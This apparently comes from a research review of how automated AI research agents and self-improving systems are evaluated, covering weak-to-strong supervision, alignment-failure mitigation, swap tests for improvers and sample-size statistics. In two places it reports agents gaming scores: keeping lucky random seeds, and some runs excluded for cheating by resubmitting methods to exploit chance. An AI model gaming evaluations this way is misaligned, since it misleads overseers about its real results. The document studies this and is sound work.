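Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A strong model has to learn from a weaker model's labels, some of which are wrong. It is a small-scale version of the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure is the performance gap recovered,

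$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{s-s_{\text{weak}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}}-s_{\text{weak}}},$$

where $s$ is the strong model's score, $s_{\text{weak}}$ the weak model's score and $s_{\text{ceiling}}$ the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the weak model were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, a strong model that reached 70% would have a PGR of 0.5.

The development task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. Both figures come from held-out test data, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and saw the PGR each time, so the test data served as selection data for them. Wen and colleagues found agents trying many random seeds and keeping those that happened to score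 well, so the 0.97 may be partly inflated.

The researchers then tested two of the methods on mathematics and code, where the task is to judge whether a solution is correct. They let themselves retune the settings but not change the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, gives the results.

| Method | Chat preferences (development task) | Mathematics | Code |
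|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Runner-up | not given | 0.75 | worse than the weak model |

The best method kept almost all of its gain on mathematics and about half on code, where its score of 0.47 was still twice the human baseline. The runner-up failed on code, probably because it depends heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which are much less accurate for code than for mathematics. Because of the retuning, the new datasets weren't entirely fresh, so these results may be slightly too high.

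Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It raised the score on a chat-preference test by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78 on the development task, so the failure isn't direct evidence about the method that transferred to mathematics and code. The test also wasn't thorough, because the method requires the model to express clear preferences between two answers, and the researchers tried only one simple way of eliciting them.

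The production data were also chat preferences, the most familiar subject in the study, but the model and training system were new. A method can fit a particular model and training system as closely as it fits a dataset, and a test suite with many datasets but only one model would not detect that kind of overfitting.

### Training methods from several benchmarks

Anthropic's summary of the weak-to-strong study recommended letting agents test their ideas on several domains and datasets during the research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used several benchmarks in this way. Its agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to retrain small models that show unwanted behaviour of ten kinds, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

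For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and tried to raise the scores on three to five benchmarks. The score on one benchmark was the fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these fractions,

$$G=\Big(\prod_{b=1}^{B}c_b\Big)^{1/B},$$

where $c_b$ is the fraction closed on benchmark $b$ and $B$ the number of benchmarks. A method that closes 0.9 of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an arithmetic mean of 0.6 but a geometric mean of zero. This guards against tricks more strongly than the ordinary average in AIDE², where a large gain on one task can make up for nothing on the others.

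The agents did not see one further benchmark for each behaviour. The method that ranked first on the visible benchmarks beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. If the methods had no general effect, this would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. But a method that lost most of its gain on the hidden benchmark would still beat the untrained model.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods for each behaviour. The benchmark was then no longer a fresh test, so they tested the chosen methods with Petri, a tool that simulates adversarial conversations and looks for misbehaviour, which they had not yet used to select anything. The methods reduced the unwanted behaviour in almost every combination of behaviour and conversation length. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as those the agents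 had used.

Petri scores improved as scores on the visible benchmarks rose, so more optimisation was still producing general gains. When the agents could optimise only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise. This supports optimising on several different benchmarks, but comparing one benchmark with three to five doesn't show how many are enough.

The weak-to-strong result seems to conflict with this, since its best method came from one development task and still transferred. This may be partly because the chat task was broader than it sounds. It used two datasets for training and two others for testing, and the agents' score covered both the familiar and the unfamiliar data. The researchers also adjusted the method's settings for each new subject.

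The agents developed a separate method for each of the ten behaviours, so the behaviours are closer to ten repetitions of the whole search than to ten new tasks for one method. The study therefore provides evidence, which the AIDE² tests lack, that the same procedure regularly finds solutions that transfer. The evidence for any single method comes from one hidden benchmark, one kind of simulated conversation and a larger model.

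The scores on the visible benchmarks warrant more caution. In presenting the study, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The agents' figure is the best of many noisy results, around 150 per search, and the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge both points. They also excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs for cheating. Some of those agents had exploited the winner's curse by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

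### Agents that improve at games

Xu and colleagues did test self-improving agents, but on games. They compared three methods: ACE keeps a growing book of written advice, AHE revises the agent's prompts, tools and code, and HyperAgents uses an improver that can edit the agent's entire code base. Testing each method on six games gives 18 method-game pairs. The table counts the comparisons that showed any improvement at each level of distance.

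| Tested on | Comparisons | Improved | Unchanged or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same instances again | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| New instances, same difficulty | 18 | 16 | 2 |
| Harder instances | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| Another game that requires the same capability | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| A game that requires a different capability | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The last row covers only HyperAgents. Of the nine scores in the row above it that didn't improve, seven fell and two stayed the same.

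The agents improved most consistently on new instances of the game they had practised on. On other games, improvements were only slightly more common than declines. All three agents that had practised on the hidden-rule game Hero got better at Sweepmine, but all three that had practised on Sweepmine got worse at Hero. Practising on the card game Combat raised HyperAgents' score on Farm from 1.048 to 1.191, slightly more than practising on Farm itself did, but lowered AHE's Farm score from 1.105 to 1.087.

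Results were worse on repeated instances than on new ones, the opposite of what we would expect from memorisation. But the comparison on repeated instances starts from the agent just before its first attempt at them, when it had often already improved on earlier instances. This leaves a shorter period of improvement, so the gain is likely to be smaller and noise can more easily turn it into a loss.

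The changes in Combat show that an improvement can be general within one task family but have no obvious use outside it. AHE and HyperAgents both wrote a program that searches through possible plans and keeps the one that leaves the player healthiest. AHE's score rose from 0.674 to 1.427 on new instances and from 0.301 to 1.196 on harder ones. The same kind of search works for any deck of cards, so the gain doesn't come from fitting particular instances. An evaluator who generated a thousand new Combat games would see a large, reliable improvement and could easily mistake it for better planning in general.

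Xu and colleagues also varied the training tasks. They trained HyperAgents on Combat using either one fixed instance or random instances of the same difficulty. Its score on new instances rose from 0.597 to 0.772 after fixed training and to 1.433 after varied training. On harder instances, it scored 0.507 after fixed training and 1.314 after varied training. The results for Hero were less clear. Varied training led to a higher score on harder instances (0.082 against 0.017) but a slightly lower score on instances of the same difficulty (0.085 against 0.100).

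These results come from games with explicit rules and limited sets of possible states, and no agent had to design an experiment. The Minecraft and maze games were each tested for new instances on only five fixed tasks, so one lucky attempt could change the sign of a comparison. The 18 pairs also aren't independent, because they share six games. The study is most useful as a warning that an agent can improve greatly on new instances of a task while getting worse at a related task.

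### Distance and the number of fresh tasks

The evidence becomes thinner as the new tasks become less like the old ones.

| What the researchers tested | Selection tasks | Closer fresh tests | More distant fresh tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rewritten research agent, AIDE² | Unstated number in three families | 50 tasks in three benchmarks: better on all three averages | One weather task: much better |
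| Methods for weak-to-strong training | One chat task with four data sources | Mathematics: both methods helped | Code: one of two helped; production model: no clear gain |
| Methods for correcting unwanted behaviour | Three to five benchmarks per behaviour | One hidden benchmark per behaviour: better on all ten | Simulated conversations: better in almost every case |
| Agents that play games | Instances of one game | New instances: 16 of 18 improved | Another capability: 5 of 8 improved |

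AIDE² has by far the largest set of fresh tasks for a research agent, but 50 of its 51 performance tests are in the nearer column. Those 50 are worth only about six independent tasks if each benchmark is one family and gains within a family have a correlation of 0.4. FML-Bench spans ten areas of machine learning, so gains on its tasks may be less correlated than that. None of the external benchmarks tests harness engineering, one of the three selection families.

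Gains don't shrink steadily as new tasks become less like the ones an agent practised on. AIDE² did best on its least familiar task, and HyperAgents gained more on Farm by practising a different game. Transfer seems to depend on whether the new task rewards the same change. Short prompts save money wherever an agent accumulates a long history, including in work on a weather model. The second-best method in weak-to-strong training needed a model whose first guesses were good, and it worked on mathematics but failed on code. An evaluator who knows what condition a change relies on can test it on new tasks where that condition is absent, which is harder than testing it on a new subject where the condition still holds.

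## Testing the improver rather than the agent it produced

An improver can produce a much better agent without getting any better at producing agents. The main run of AIDE² used the same commercial agent as its improver throughout, so the rise in grade is not evidence that the improver got better. To find out whether improvers improve, researchers need a separate experiment in which an earlier and a later improver start from the same agent. Few have run one. AIDE²'s experiment was inconclusive. An experiment with another system gave a much clearer result, but its starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format.

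### Why a better agent may be no better as an improver

Getting better at a task can also make an agent better at improving itself, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that this depends on the task. An improver writes code, so an agent that gets better at repairing software may also get better at editing its own code, while one that gets better at writing poetry probably won't.

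Research agents are closer to the programming case. One of the three task families in AIDE²'s selection suite consists of improving the prompts and memory of other AI systems, which is much like the improver's own job. But when an agent works on a task, its prompts and experiments share a fixed budget, so AIDE²'s shorter prompts left money for more experiments. In the outer loop, as Srikanth and colleagues note, grading a rewrite costs far more than proposing it, so shorter prompts would save little. The final agent's rule for choosing among five strategies also needs enough attempts to learn which ones work, and the outer loop made only 99.

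Even in programming, an agent's own benchmark score can diverge from the performance of the descendants it produces. Chen and colleagues cite the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a system of self-modifying coding agents, as an example.

### Each improver seen only with its own agent

Let $g(s,I)$ be the expected gain on fresh tasks when improver $I$ works on agent $s$ with a fixed budget. A later improver $I'$ is better than an earlier one $I$ for that agent if $g(s,I')>g(s,I)$. In a loop that changes both the agent and the improver, the earlier improver works on the earlier agent and the later improver on the later agent, so the results don't show how much the later improver would have improved the earlier agent.

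Chen and colleagues give an example with two agents, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver would raise A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If the earlier improver works on A and the later one on B, the later one's gain is 0.7 larger, even though the two improvers are equally good. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows show two invented cases that would produce the same observations.

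| True situation | Earlier improver on A (observed) | Later improver on A | Earlier improver on B | Later improver on B (observed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The improvers are equally good | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The later improver is better | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The later improver is worse | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Choosing agents with equal scores doesn't solve the problem. Agents A and B might both score zero, A because its answers are wrong and B only because of a formatting error in all its answers that any competent improver would fix.

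Chen and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose that the agent's state, including any relevant history, determines which improver the loop has at that point, so that $I_t=\phi(S_t)$. Let $K(\cdot\mid s,I)$ be the probability distribution of the next agent and its measured gain. The loop only ever draws from $K(\cdot\mid s,\phi(s))$. Now define a second distribution,

$$\tilde K(\cdot\mid s,I)=K(\cdot\mid s,\phi(s))\quad\text{for every } I,$$

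under which replacing the improver changes nothing. Both distributions give the same probabilities for everything that could happen in any run from any starting agent. Rerunning the loop a thousand times therefore can't show whether the improver matters, just as repeated trials on the selection tasks couldn't separate a general agent from one with a stored recipe for each task.

The proof assumes a strict link between agent and improver. In practice, random edits may leave two runs with almost the same agent but different improvers, which would provide some information. But loops that change their improver only through their own accepted rewrites come close to the strict case.

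The shape of the improvement curve also doesn't show whether the improver itself got better. In ECG-RSI, a system that improves models for reading electrocardiograms, successive rounds gained 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points on seven external benchmarks. The improver may have become worse, stayed the same while the easy improvements ran out, or become better but not by enough to make up for the harder work.

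### The swap test

A swap test supplies the missing observations. The evaluator gives the earlier and later improvers identical copies of one starting agent and the same budget for proposing and grading rewrites. Each improver returns its best agent, and the evaluator tests the two agents on fresh tasks. The difference between their scores estimates $g(s,I')-g(s,I)$.

MetaRSI is a system that also updates its own improver. To test the updated improver, its developers made two copies of one released system and improved one copy with the original improver and the other with the updated one, using the same budget and sealed data. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2.

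Everything except the improver must be the same at the start, including stored notes and code. Chen and colleagues rejected a comparison by SwarmRSI, a group of scientific agents that pass on their research records, because the records carried parts of solutions into the new tasks. An improver with such records might win because it received useful code, even if it was no better at improving agents.

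How the final agents are graded also matters. MASS did compare two improvers from a common start, with the same model serving as agent, judge and improver. The system improved according to language-model judges, but its scores stayed flat on two benchmarks that check answers by running code.

Many studies run the whole loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with a frozen one. This shows whether letting the improver change improves the results of a full run. After the first few rounds, though, the two improvers are working on different agents, so the comparison doesn't show that a later improver would beat an earlier one on the same agent.

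### One starting agent is a sample of one

Each task is one observation when evaluators test an agent, but when they test an improver, one observation is a starting agent together with its selection suite. The improver takes that pair as input and is meant to produce a better agent, so the tasks in the suite are data within one observation.

The amount of evidence in such a test is easy to overestimate. Suppose an evaluator compares two improvers from one starting agent, runs each loop three times with 50 rewrites per loop, and grades every rewrite on 20 tasks with three repeats. That takes 18,000 agent runs. The study still has only one starting agent and one suite, so its sample size for a claim about improvers in general is one.

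The earlier variance formula has a close counterpart here. Let $\sigma_S^2$ be the variance of the later improver's true advantage between starting points, and $\sigma_L^2$ the variance in the result when the same improver repeats the loop from the same start, including errors in testing the final agent. With $S$ independent starting points and $L$ loops per improver from each, the variance of the average advantage is

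$$\frac{\sigma_S^2}{S}+\frac{2\sigma_L^2}{SL}.$$

The 2 appears because the advantage is a difference between two improvers' results. If $\sigma_S=0.05$ and $\sigma_L=0.03$, then 60 loops give a standard error of 0.051 when they all share one starting point and 0.018 when they are spread over ten. Adding more loops from a single starting point cannot reduce the error below 0.05.

The starting agents also need to be fresh. The improver from the earlier example, which can only shorten prompts, could win every swap test that starts with a wordy prompt and lose all the others. This would be meta-overfitting of the improver, and testing the final agents on hundreds of fresh tasks wouldn't reveal it, because their shorter prompts would help on those tasks too.

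### AIDE²'s ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues ran a swap test, which they call an ignition test. They used one of the agents AIDE² had discovered as the improver and compared it with Weco's commercial agent, the improver in the main run. Each improver ran the loop three times from the same start, and they ended with grades of 0.780 and 0.782.

The discovered agent produced further rewrites that the loop accepted. This is weak evidence by itself, because the loop would accept some rewrites by luck even if nothing improved. Srikanth and colleagues conclude that they can't decisively distinguish the two improvers, given the noise in both loops and the cost of more runs.

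Such a small difference doesn't show that the improvers are equally good. If final grades vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, an ordinary t-test with three runs per improver has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.06, which is most of the 0.075 that the entire main run gained. To detect a difference of 0.01 with the same reliability, the researchers would need about 64 runs of each improver. If each run took eight days, like the main run, all the runs together would take almost three years of computing.

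Even a clear win on the grade would not have shown whether the better improver's agents were better at research or only at the selection tasks. The discovered agent was developed from the simplified AIDE that the loop started with, not from the commercial agent. Comparing it with the simplified AIDE would show whether the rewriting had made this line of agents better improvers, while comparing it with the commercial agent shows whether it can replace what Weco already had.

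### An evolved improver in a new domain

Zhang and colleagues obtained a much larger effect with hyperagents. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which solves tasks, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including itself. The meta agent is the improver. The system keeps an archive of working versions and chooses which to rewrite next, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The language models, the evaluation and the rule for choosing versions stay fixed.

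The researchers ran this system five times, for 100 rounds each, on two tasks at once. The agent had to predict whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper, and write the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. They then gave one hyperagent from each run a third task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems, where its grade had to match an expert's.

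Their measure of an improver is called improvement@k, or imp@k. They freeze a meta agent $M$ and let it generate up to $k$ new task agents, starting from task agent $A$. They choose the best one, $A^{*}$, by its score on validation tasks and then calculate

$$\mathrm{imp@}k(M,A)=r_{\text{test}}(A^{*})-r_{\text{test}}(A),$$

where $r_{\text{test}}$ is the score on separate test tasks. This estimates $g(A,M)$ for a budget of $k$ rewrites. Because the test tasks play no part in choosing $A^{*}$, picking the best of many agents doesn't inflate the result.

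To decide which hyperagent to take from each run, Zhang and colleagues gave every version $v$ a growth score,

$$G(v)=\operatorname*{mean}_{w}\big[\,0.6^{\,n(v,w)}\,(q_w-q_v)\,\big].$$

The average covers every descendant $w$ of the version $v$, where $q$ is a version's score on the original jobs and $n(v,w)$ is the number of rewrites between $v$ and $w$. A version gets a high growth score if its close descendants do much better than it does. This could mean that it has a good meta agent or that its task agent is poor and has an obvious fault, which is the identification problem again. But the growth score only determines which hyperagents enter the transfer test, so this ambiguity doesn't bias that test's comparison between meta agents.

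Chen and colleagues didn't count the original transfer experiment as a swap test, because each evolved meta agent moved to the new job with its own evolved task agent. The version of *Hyperagents* dated 3 November 2026, after the cutoff for their review, reports an experiment that separates the two. Zhang and colleagues removed the changes to either the task agent or the meta agent and ran 50 rounds under each condition.

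| Evolved parts used in the new job | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 | 0.00 (0.00–0.13) |
| Task agent only | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.10 (0.00–0.56) |
| Meta agent only | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.62 (0.55–0.66) |
| Both | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.63 (0.54–0.63) |

The first and third rows form a swap test because they differ only in the meta agent. Both conditions start from the same initial task agent and allow 50 rewrites. All five runs with an evolved meta agent beat all five runs with the initial one. If the meta agents were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in 252. With only five runs per condition, each interval extends from the lowest result to the highest, so it is less precise than it looks.

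The evolved meta agents had acquired features that could plausibly help with any task. One recorded scores across versions and calculated whether they were rising. Another stored notes, for example that one version was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, and that the next should combine its reasoning with a different version's balance. The experiment transferred each meta agent whole, so it doesn't show which features mattered.

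The Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system, provides a further control. It uses a fixed, handwritten step to decide what the agent should improve. After researchers adapted that step to the two original jobs, its best agents scored 0.590 on paper review and 0.348 on the robot task, compared with 0.710 and 0.372 for the hyperagents. Neither difference was statistically significant. Yet when these agents were moved to mathematics grading, their median imp@50 was 0.0, with an interval from 0.0 to 0.010. The two systems' agents therefore performed similarly on the original jobs but differed greatly as improvers, though this comparison is less controlled than the swap test because the systems also generate new agents by different procedures.

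### A starting agent with an easy fault

The initial task agent scored zero on mathematics grading because its answers weren't in the required format, so the score gives almost no information about how well the underlying language model can grade mathematics. A large part of the 0.62 gain may therefore come from fixing the format, and Zhang and colleagues don't report what the initial agent would score with only that change.

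The initial agent had the same formatting fault in paper review, one of the two tasks on which the meta agents had evolved. The meta agents may therefore have learned to fix this kind of fault before they were tested on mathematics grading, even though the subject was new to them. The initial meta agent was also a very weak baseline. It was told only to modify any part of the code, and in most runs it apparently failed to fix the format in 50 attempts. A swap test that starts from a task agent that already answers in the right format would show whether the evolved meta agents can do more than fix the format.

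Two other results suggest that the advantage depends heavily on the starting point. One experiment started with an evolved meta agent and ProofAutoGrader, a grader that people had designed for this benchmark. After 200 rounds, the score on 100 test problems rose from 0.670 to 0.700, or three more correct grades. On the full benchmark, which includes the problems used during development, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601. The initial meta agent was not run from the same start, so the experiment shows that the grader improved but not that the evolved meta agent is better at improving it.

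In the other experiment, both the evolved and the initial hyperagents worked on mathematics grading for 200 rounds and could keep changing their meta agents. The evolved hyperagents reached 0.640 (0.550–0.720) and the initial ones 0.610 (0.510–0.680), a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues read this as a sign that improvements can accumulate from one run to the next. The result fits equally well with a head start that disappears once the initial hyperagents have had time to fix their format.

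Chen and colleagues set a higher standard for claims of compounding, where the improver's advantage grows over time. They ask for the total cost and for repeated swap tests that show increasing gains over a stated number of rounds.

Each condition in the transfer experiment involved up to 50,000 attempts at training and validation problems, from 50 agents in each of five runs. The experiment tested five evolved improvers, which is some evidence that the method regularly produces good ones. But it used only one initial task agent and one kind of job, so it doesn't show how their advantage varies between starting points.

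### What published studies test

Chen and colleagues measured how often researchers run the necessary tests. They searched the titles and abstracts of preprints for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants, found 173 records, and kept 114 studies that had run and evaluated an improvement loop.

Of the 90 studies that call their own systems recursively self-improving, 60% evaluate them on tasks that weren't used for selection, and 22% test two or more reruns of the full loop. Only 37% compare their loop with a method that uses the same budget without recursion, such as taking the best of many independent attempts. Weaker baselines are common. Most of the studies (73%) report a single run of the loop or don't say how many they ran.

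The gap is widest for claims about improvers. Of the 90 studies, 26 claim a better improver, and 23 of these report some related comparison.

| Comparison | Studies |
|---|---|
| Earlier and later improver from identical starts, equal budgets | 4 |
| Earlier and later improver from identical starts, budgets not stated as equal | 3 |
| Whole loop with a changing improver and with a frozen one | 7 |
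| Other, such as freezing the evaluator or using a different method | 9 |
| None | 3 |

The researchers' own process won 22 of the 23 comparisons. The exception was STOP, one of the four studies in the first row, whose result was mixed because it depended on the language model. AIDE² isn't among the 26 because its developers ran a swap test but didn't claim a better improver.

The four studies are 15% of those that make the claim, with a 95% interval of 6% to 34%. The search also missed work that doesn't use the phrase "recursive self-improvement". As a check, Chen and colleagues examined 20 established works from another survey, almost none of which their search had covered. Eight claimed a better improver, and only STOP had compared an earlier improver with a later one using the same starting point and budget for both.

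### Errors in the survey

For the survey's first round of coding, a language model read each study and filled in 30 items. A person then independently coded a random sample of 30 studies, and the two disagreed on 177 of the 900 items. A third reader, who didn't know which answers came from whom, sided with the person on 174 of those. So the language model was wrong on about 19% of the sampled items, not counting any mistakes that both coders made.

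Of the sampled studies, 29 remained eligible after the rules were tightened, and 22 of those describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. According to the corrected codes, 45% of these 22 studies evaluated their systems on tasks not used for selection and 14% had two or more tested reruns, which are the lower figures given earlier. The survey's method for calculating intervals gives plausible ranges of 27% to 65% for the first figure and 5% to 33% for the second.

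Chen and colleagues used the disagreements to clarify their coding rules and recoded the remaining studies with the language model's help. Nobody checked most of those codes individually. The table compares these codes with the corrected sample, including studies that mention recursive self-improvement only as motivation.

| Item | Corrected sample (29 studies) | Other studies (85) |
|---|---|---|
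| Evaluation on tasks unused for selection | 41% | 64% |
| Two or more tested reruns | 14% | 25% |
| Control with shuffled or no useful feedback | 28% | 15% |
| Claims that go beyond what the study tested | 55% | 19% |

Random sampling could explain some of these differences, but probably not the last, which is too large. The survey probably overstates the studies' use of independent evaluation and misses many cases where their claims go beyond what they tested. It may also miss some controls that the studies ran.

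The count of four swap tests is more reliable, because a separate coder who had not seen the earlier codes examined every study that claimed a better improver. The two codings matched on the type of comparison in 81% of cases. Many of the disagreements were about whether a paper had stated equal budgets, which affects how studies are divided between the first two rows of the table above. Even if all seven studies in those rows had used equal budgets, only about a quarter of the 26 studies would have compared the two improvers from the same start.

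## Choosing how many tasks, families and repeats to run

The number of fresh tasks an evaluator needs depends on the claim. About eight are enough, on average, to tell a policy that improves nine tasks in ten from one that only memorised its selection tasks. Detecting an average gain of 0.10 takes about 55 tasks, with the variances assumed so far. Showing that an agent improves at least 95% of tasks takes 59 wins without a loss. These numbers assume independent tasks, so a suite with many similar tasks has to be larger.

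### The share of tasks an agent improves

Suppose a rewritten agent beats the original on all $T$ fresh tasks in a test. If it improves a share $p$ of all such tasks, the chance of a perfect record is $p^T$. The 95% lower bound on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\min}=0.05^{1/T}.$$

| Fresh tasks, all improved | Lower bound on the share improved |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
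| 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

Five wins out of five are therefore compatible with an agent that fails to improve on 45% of tasks. One loss in 20 tasks lowers the bound from 0.86 to 0.78, and allowing for one loss raises the number of tasks needed to reach 0.95 from 59 to 93. The final agent from AIDE² beat the starting agent on all four external benchmarks. If each benchmark counts as one observation, we can conclude only that it would do so on at least 47% of such benchmarks.

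The bound applies to the share of tasks on which the new agent would come out ahead in a test of the same length. This differs from the share with a true gain, because a task with no true gain still produces a win about half the time. Estimating the share with a true gain requires enough repeats to get the sign right on each task, which can take dozens of runs when gains are small. The bound also doesn't depend on the size of the gains, so an agent that gained 0.001 on every task would do as well as one that gained 0.10.

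### The average gain

For a claim about the average gain $\Delta$, the required number of tasks follows from the variance formula:

$$T=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2}{\Delta^2}\left(\sigma_T^2+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{R}\right).$$

The two $z$ values are 1.96 for a 5% significance level and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Miller derives a similar formula for language-model tests and suggests using it to decide how many questions to commission for a new test.

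With $\sigma_T=0.20$, $\sigma_R=0.30$ and three runs per task, an evaluator needs about 55 tasks to detect a gain of 0.10. With unlimited runs they still need about 32. A gain of 0.05 takes four times as many tasks, or about 220 with three runs each. With only 20 tasks and three runs each, they can reliably detect only gains of about 0.17 or more.

The number of tasks needed depends heavily on $\sigma_T$, which few people have measured for research agents. With three runs per task, detecting a gain of 0.10 would take 32 tasks if $\sigma_T$ were 0.10 and 95 if it were 0.30.

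An agent can improve clearly on average and still get worse at many tasks. If true gains across tasks follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.20, the agent gets better at 69% of tasks and worse at the other 31%. Anyone claiming that the agent rarely gets worse at a task should therefore report the share of tasks improved as well as the average gain.

### Adding tasks until the evidence is strong

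An evaluator can also test fresh tasks one at a time and stop when the evidence is strong enough. Suppose a general policy would win on 70% of fresh tasks, while a memorising policy would win on 50%, by luck. By the earlier version of Bayes' rule, each win multiplies the odds in favour of the general policy by $0.7/0.5=1.4$, and each loss multiplies them by $0.3/0.5=0.6$. If the policy really is general, the logarithm of the odds rises by an average of

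$$0.7\ln 1.4+0.3\ln 0.6=0.082$$

per task. Odds of 20 to 1 have a logarithm of about 3.0, so it takes about $3.0/0.082$, or 36, tasks to reach them from even odds. If the general policy would win on 90% of tasks, it takes about eight.

This procedure is Abraham Wald's sequential test. If the odds start even, a memorising policy has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 to 1, however often the evaluator checks. In an ordinary significance test, repeated checking raises the false positive rate.

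The test compares only two possibilities, and the truth may lie between them. For a policy that wins on 60% of tasks, the test would need about 50 tasks on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in either direction, and it would favor each possibility almost equally often. Run noise also slows the test. The agent described above, with a mean gain of 0.10, gets better at 69% of tasks but comes out ahead on only 65% of tasks after three runs each. At that rate, the test needs about 66 tasks to reach 20 to 1. Counting wins is inefficient here because it ignores their size.

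### More tasks or more repeats

A new task costs money to build and check, and each run on it costs model calls and computing. Let $c_T$ be the cost of adding a task and $c_R$ the cost of one run, in which both versions of the agent attempt the task. A test with $T$ tasks and $R$ runs each then costs $T(c_T+Rc_R)$. The variance of the average gain multiplied by this cost is

$$\left(\sigma_T^2+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{R}\right)(c_T+Rc_R)=\sigma_T^2c_T+\sigma_R^2c_R+\sigma_T^2c_R\,R+\frac{\sigma_R^2c_T}{R}.$$

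Only the last two terms depend on $R$. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$R=\sqrt{\frac{c_T}{c_R}\cdot\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_T^2}}.$$

The formula for the best number of repeats doesn't include the budget, so a larger budget should go to more tasks, with the same number of repeats on each. With the usual variances and a task that costs as much as 20 runs, the best number of repeats is about seven. The table shows the total cost, in runs, of detecting a gain of 0.10.

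| Runs per task | Tasks needed | Cost if a task costs 20 runs | Cost if tasks are free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 2,163 | 103 |
| 3 | 55 | 1,265 | 165 |
| 7 | 42 | 1,134 | 294 |
| 20 | 35 | 1,400 | 700 |

The total cost changes little near the best value, so an evaluator needs only rough estimates of the prices and variances. Medical researchers use the same formula to decide how many patients to recruit from each clinic. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* applies it to repeated measurements of one person. If a person costs 60 units to recruit and each measurement costs 10, the formula gives 3.74 measurements per person. By direct calculation, the total cost is 12,180 with one measurement, 8,400 with four and 9,660 with eight.

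If tasks take almost no resources to add, it is best to run each one once. For a fixed total number of runs, $TR$, spreading them over more tasks reduces $\sigma_T^2/T$ and leaves $\sigma_R^2/(TR)$ unchanged. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) finds a similar trade-off for language models that grade answers, where one part of the noise also stays constant for a given total number of calls.

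There are two practical exceptions. First, with one run per task, an evaluator can't separate run noise from differences between tasks. *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three runs per item for this reason, though repeating only some of the tasks a few times would also give an estimate of the noise. Second, the supply of tasks may run out. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), differences between questions explain about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, so the best plan is to add new questions first, then new wordings of the prompt once all 200 available questions are used. A plan that could only add questions stopped improving at that point.

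An evaluator can also adjust the plan to the results. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) repeats some tasks and calculates the margin of error from the disagreements between runs, so the confidence interval can be narrower when the repeats agree closely. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, its intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations. The median reduction was 30.6%, with both methods using 1,100 outputs.

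### How many families

If tasks come in families, the evaluator has to decide how many families to include and how many tasks to take from each. The table gives the smallest suites that can detect a gain of 0.10 with three runs per task, when gains within a family have a correlation of 0.4.

| Tasks per family | Families | Total tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 55 |
| 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 10 | 17 | 170 |
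| 20 | 15 | 300 |

Adding tasks cannot make up for having fewer than 13 families. Three tasks per family is a reasonable compromise if starting a new family costs about three times as much as adding a task and its runs to an existing one. In that case, the allocation formula gives 3.2 tasks per family when families take the place of tasks and tasks take the place of runs.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested how well such calculations predict real results. One of its benchmarks, GSM-Symbolic, makes many variants of each school mathematics problem by changing details in a template. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 problems were ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points, so two equally good models could easily differ by ten points. The correlation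 between results on variants of the same template was 0.74, so going from five to ten variants per template would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

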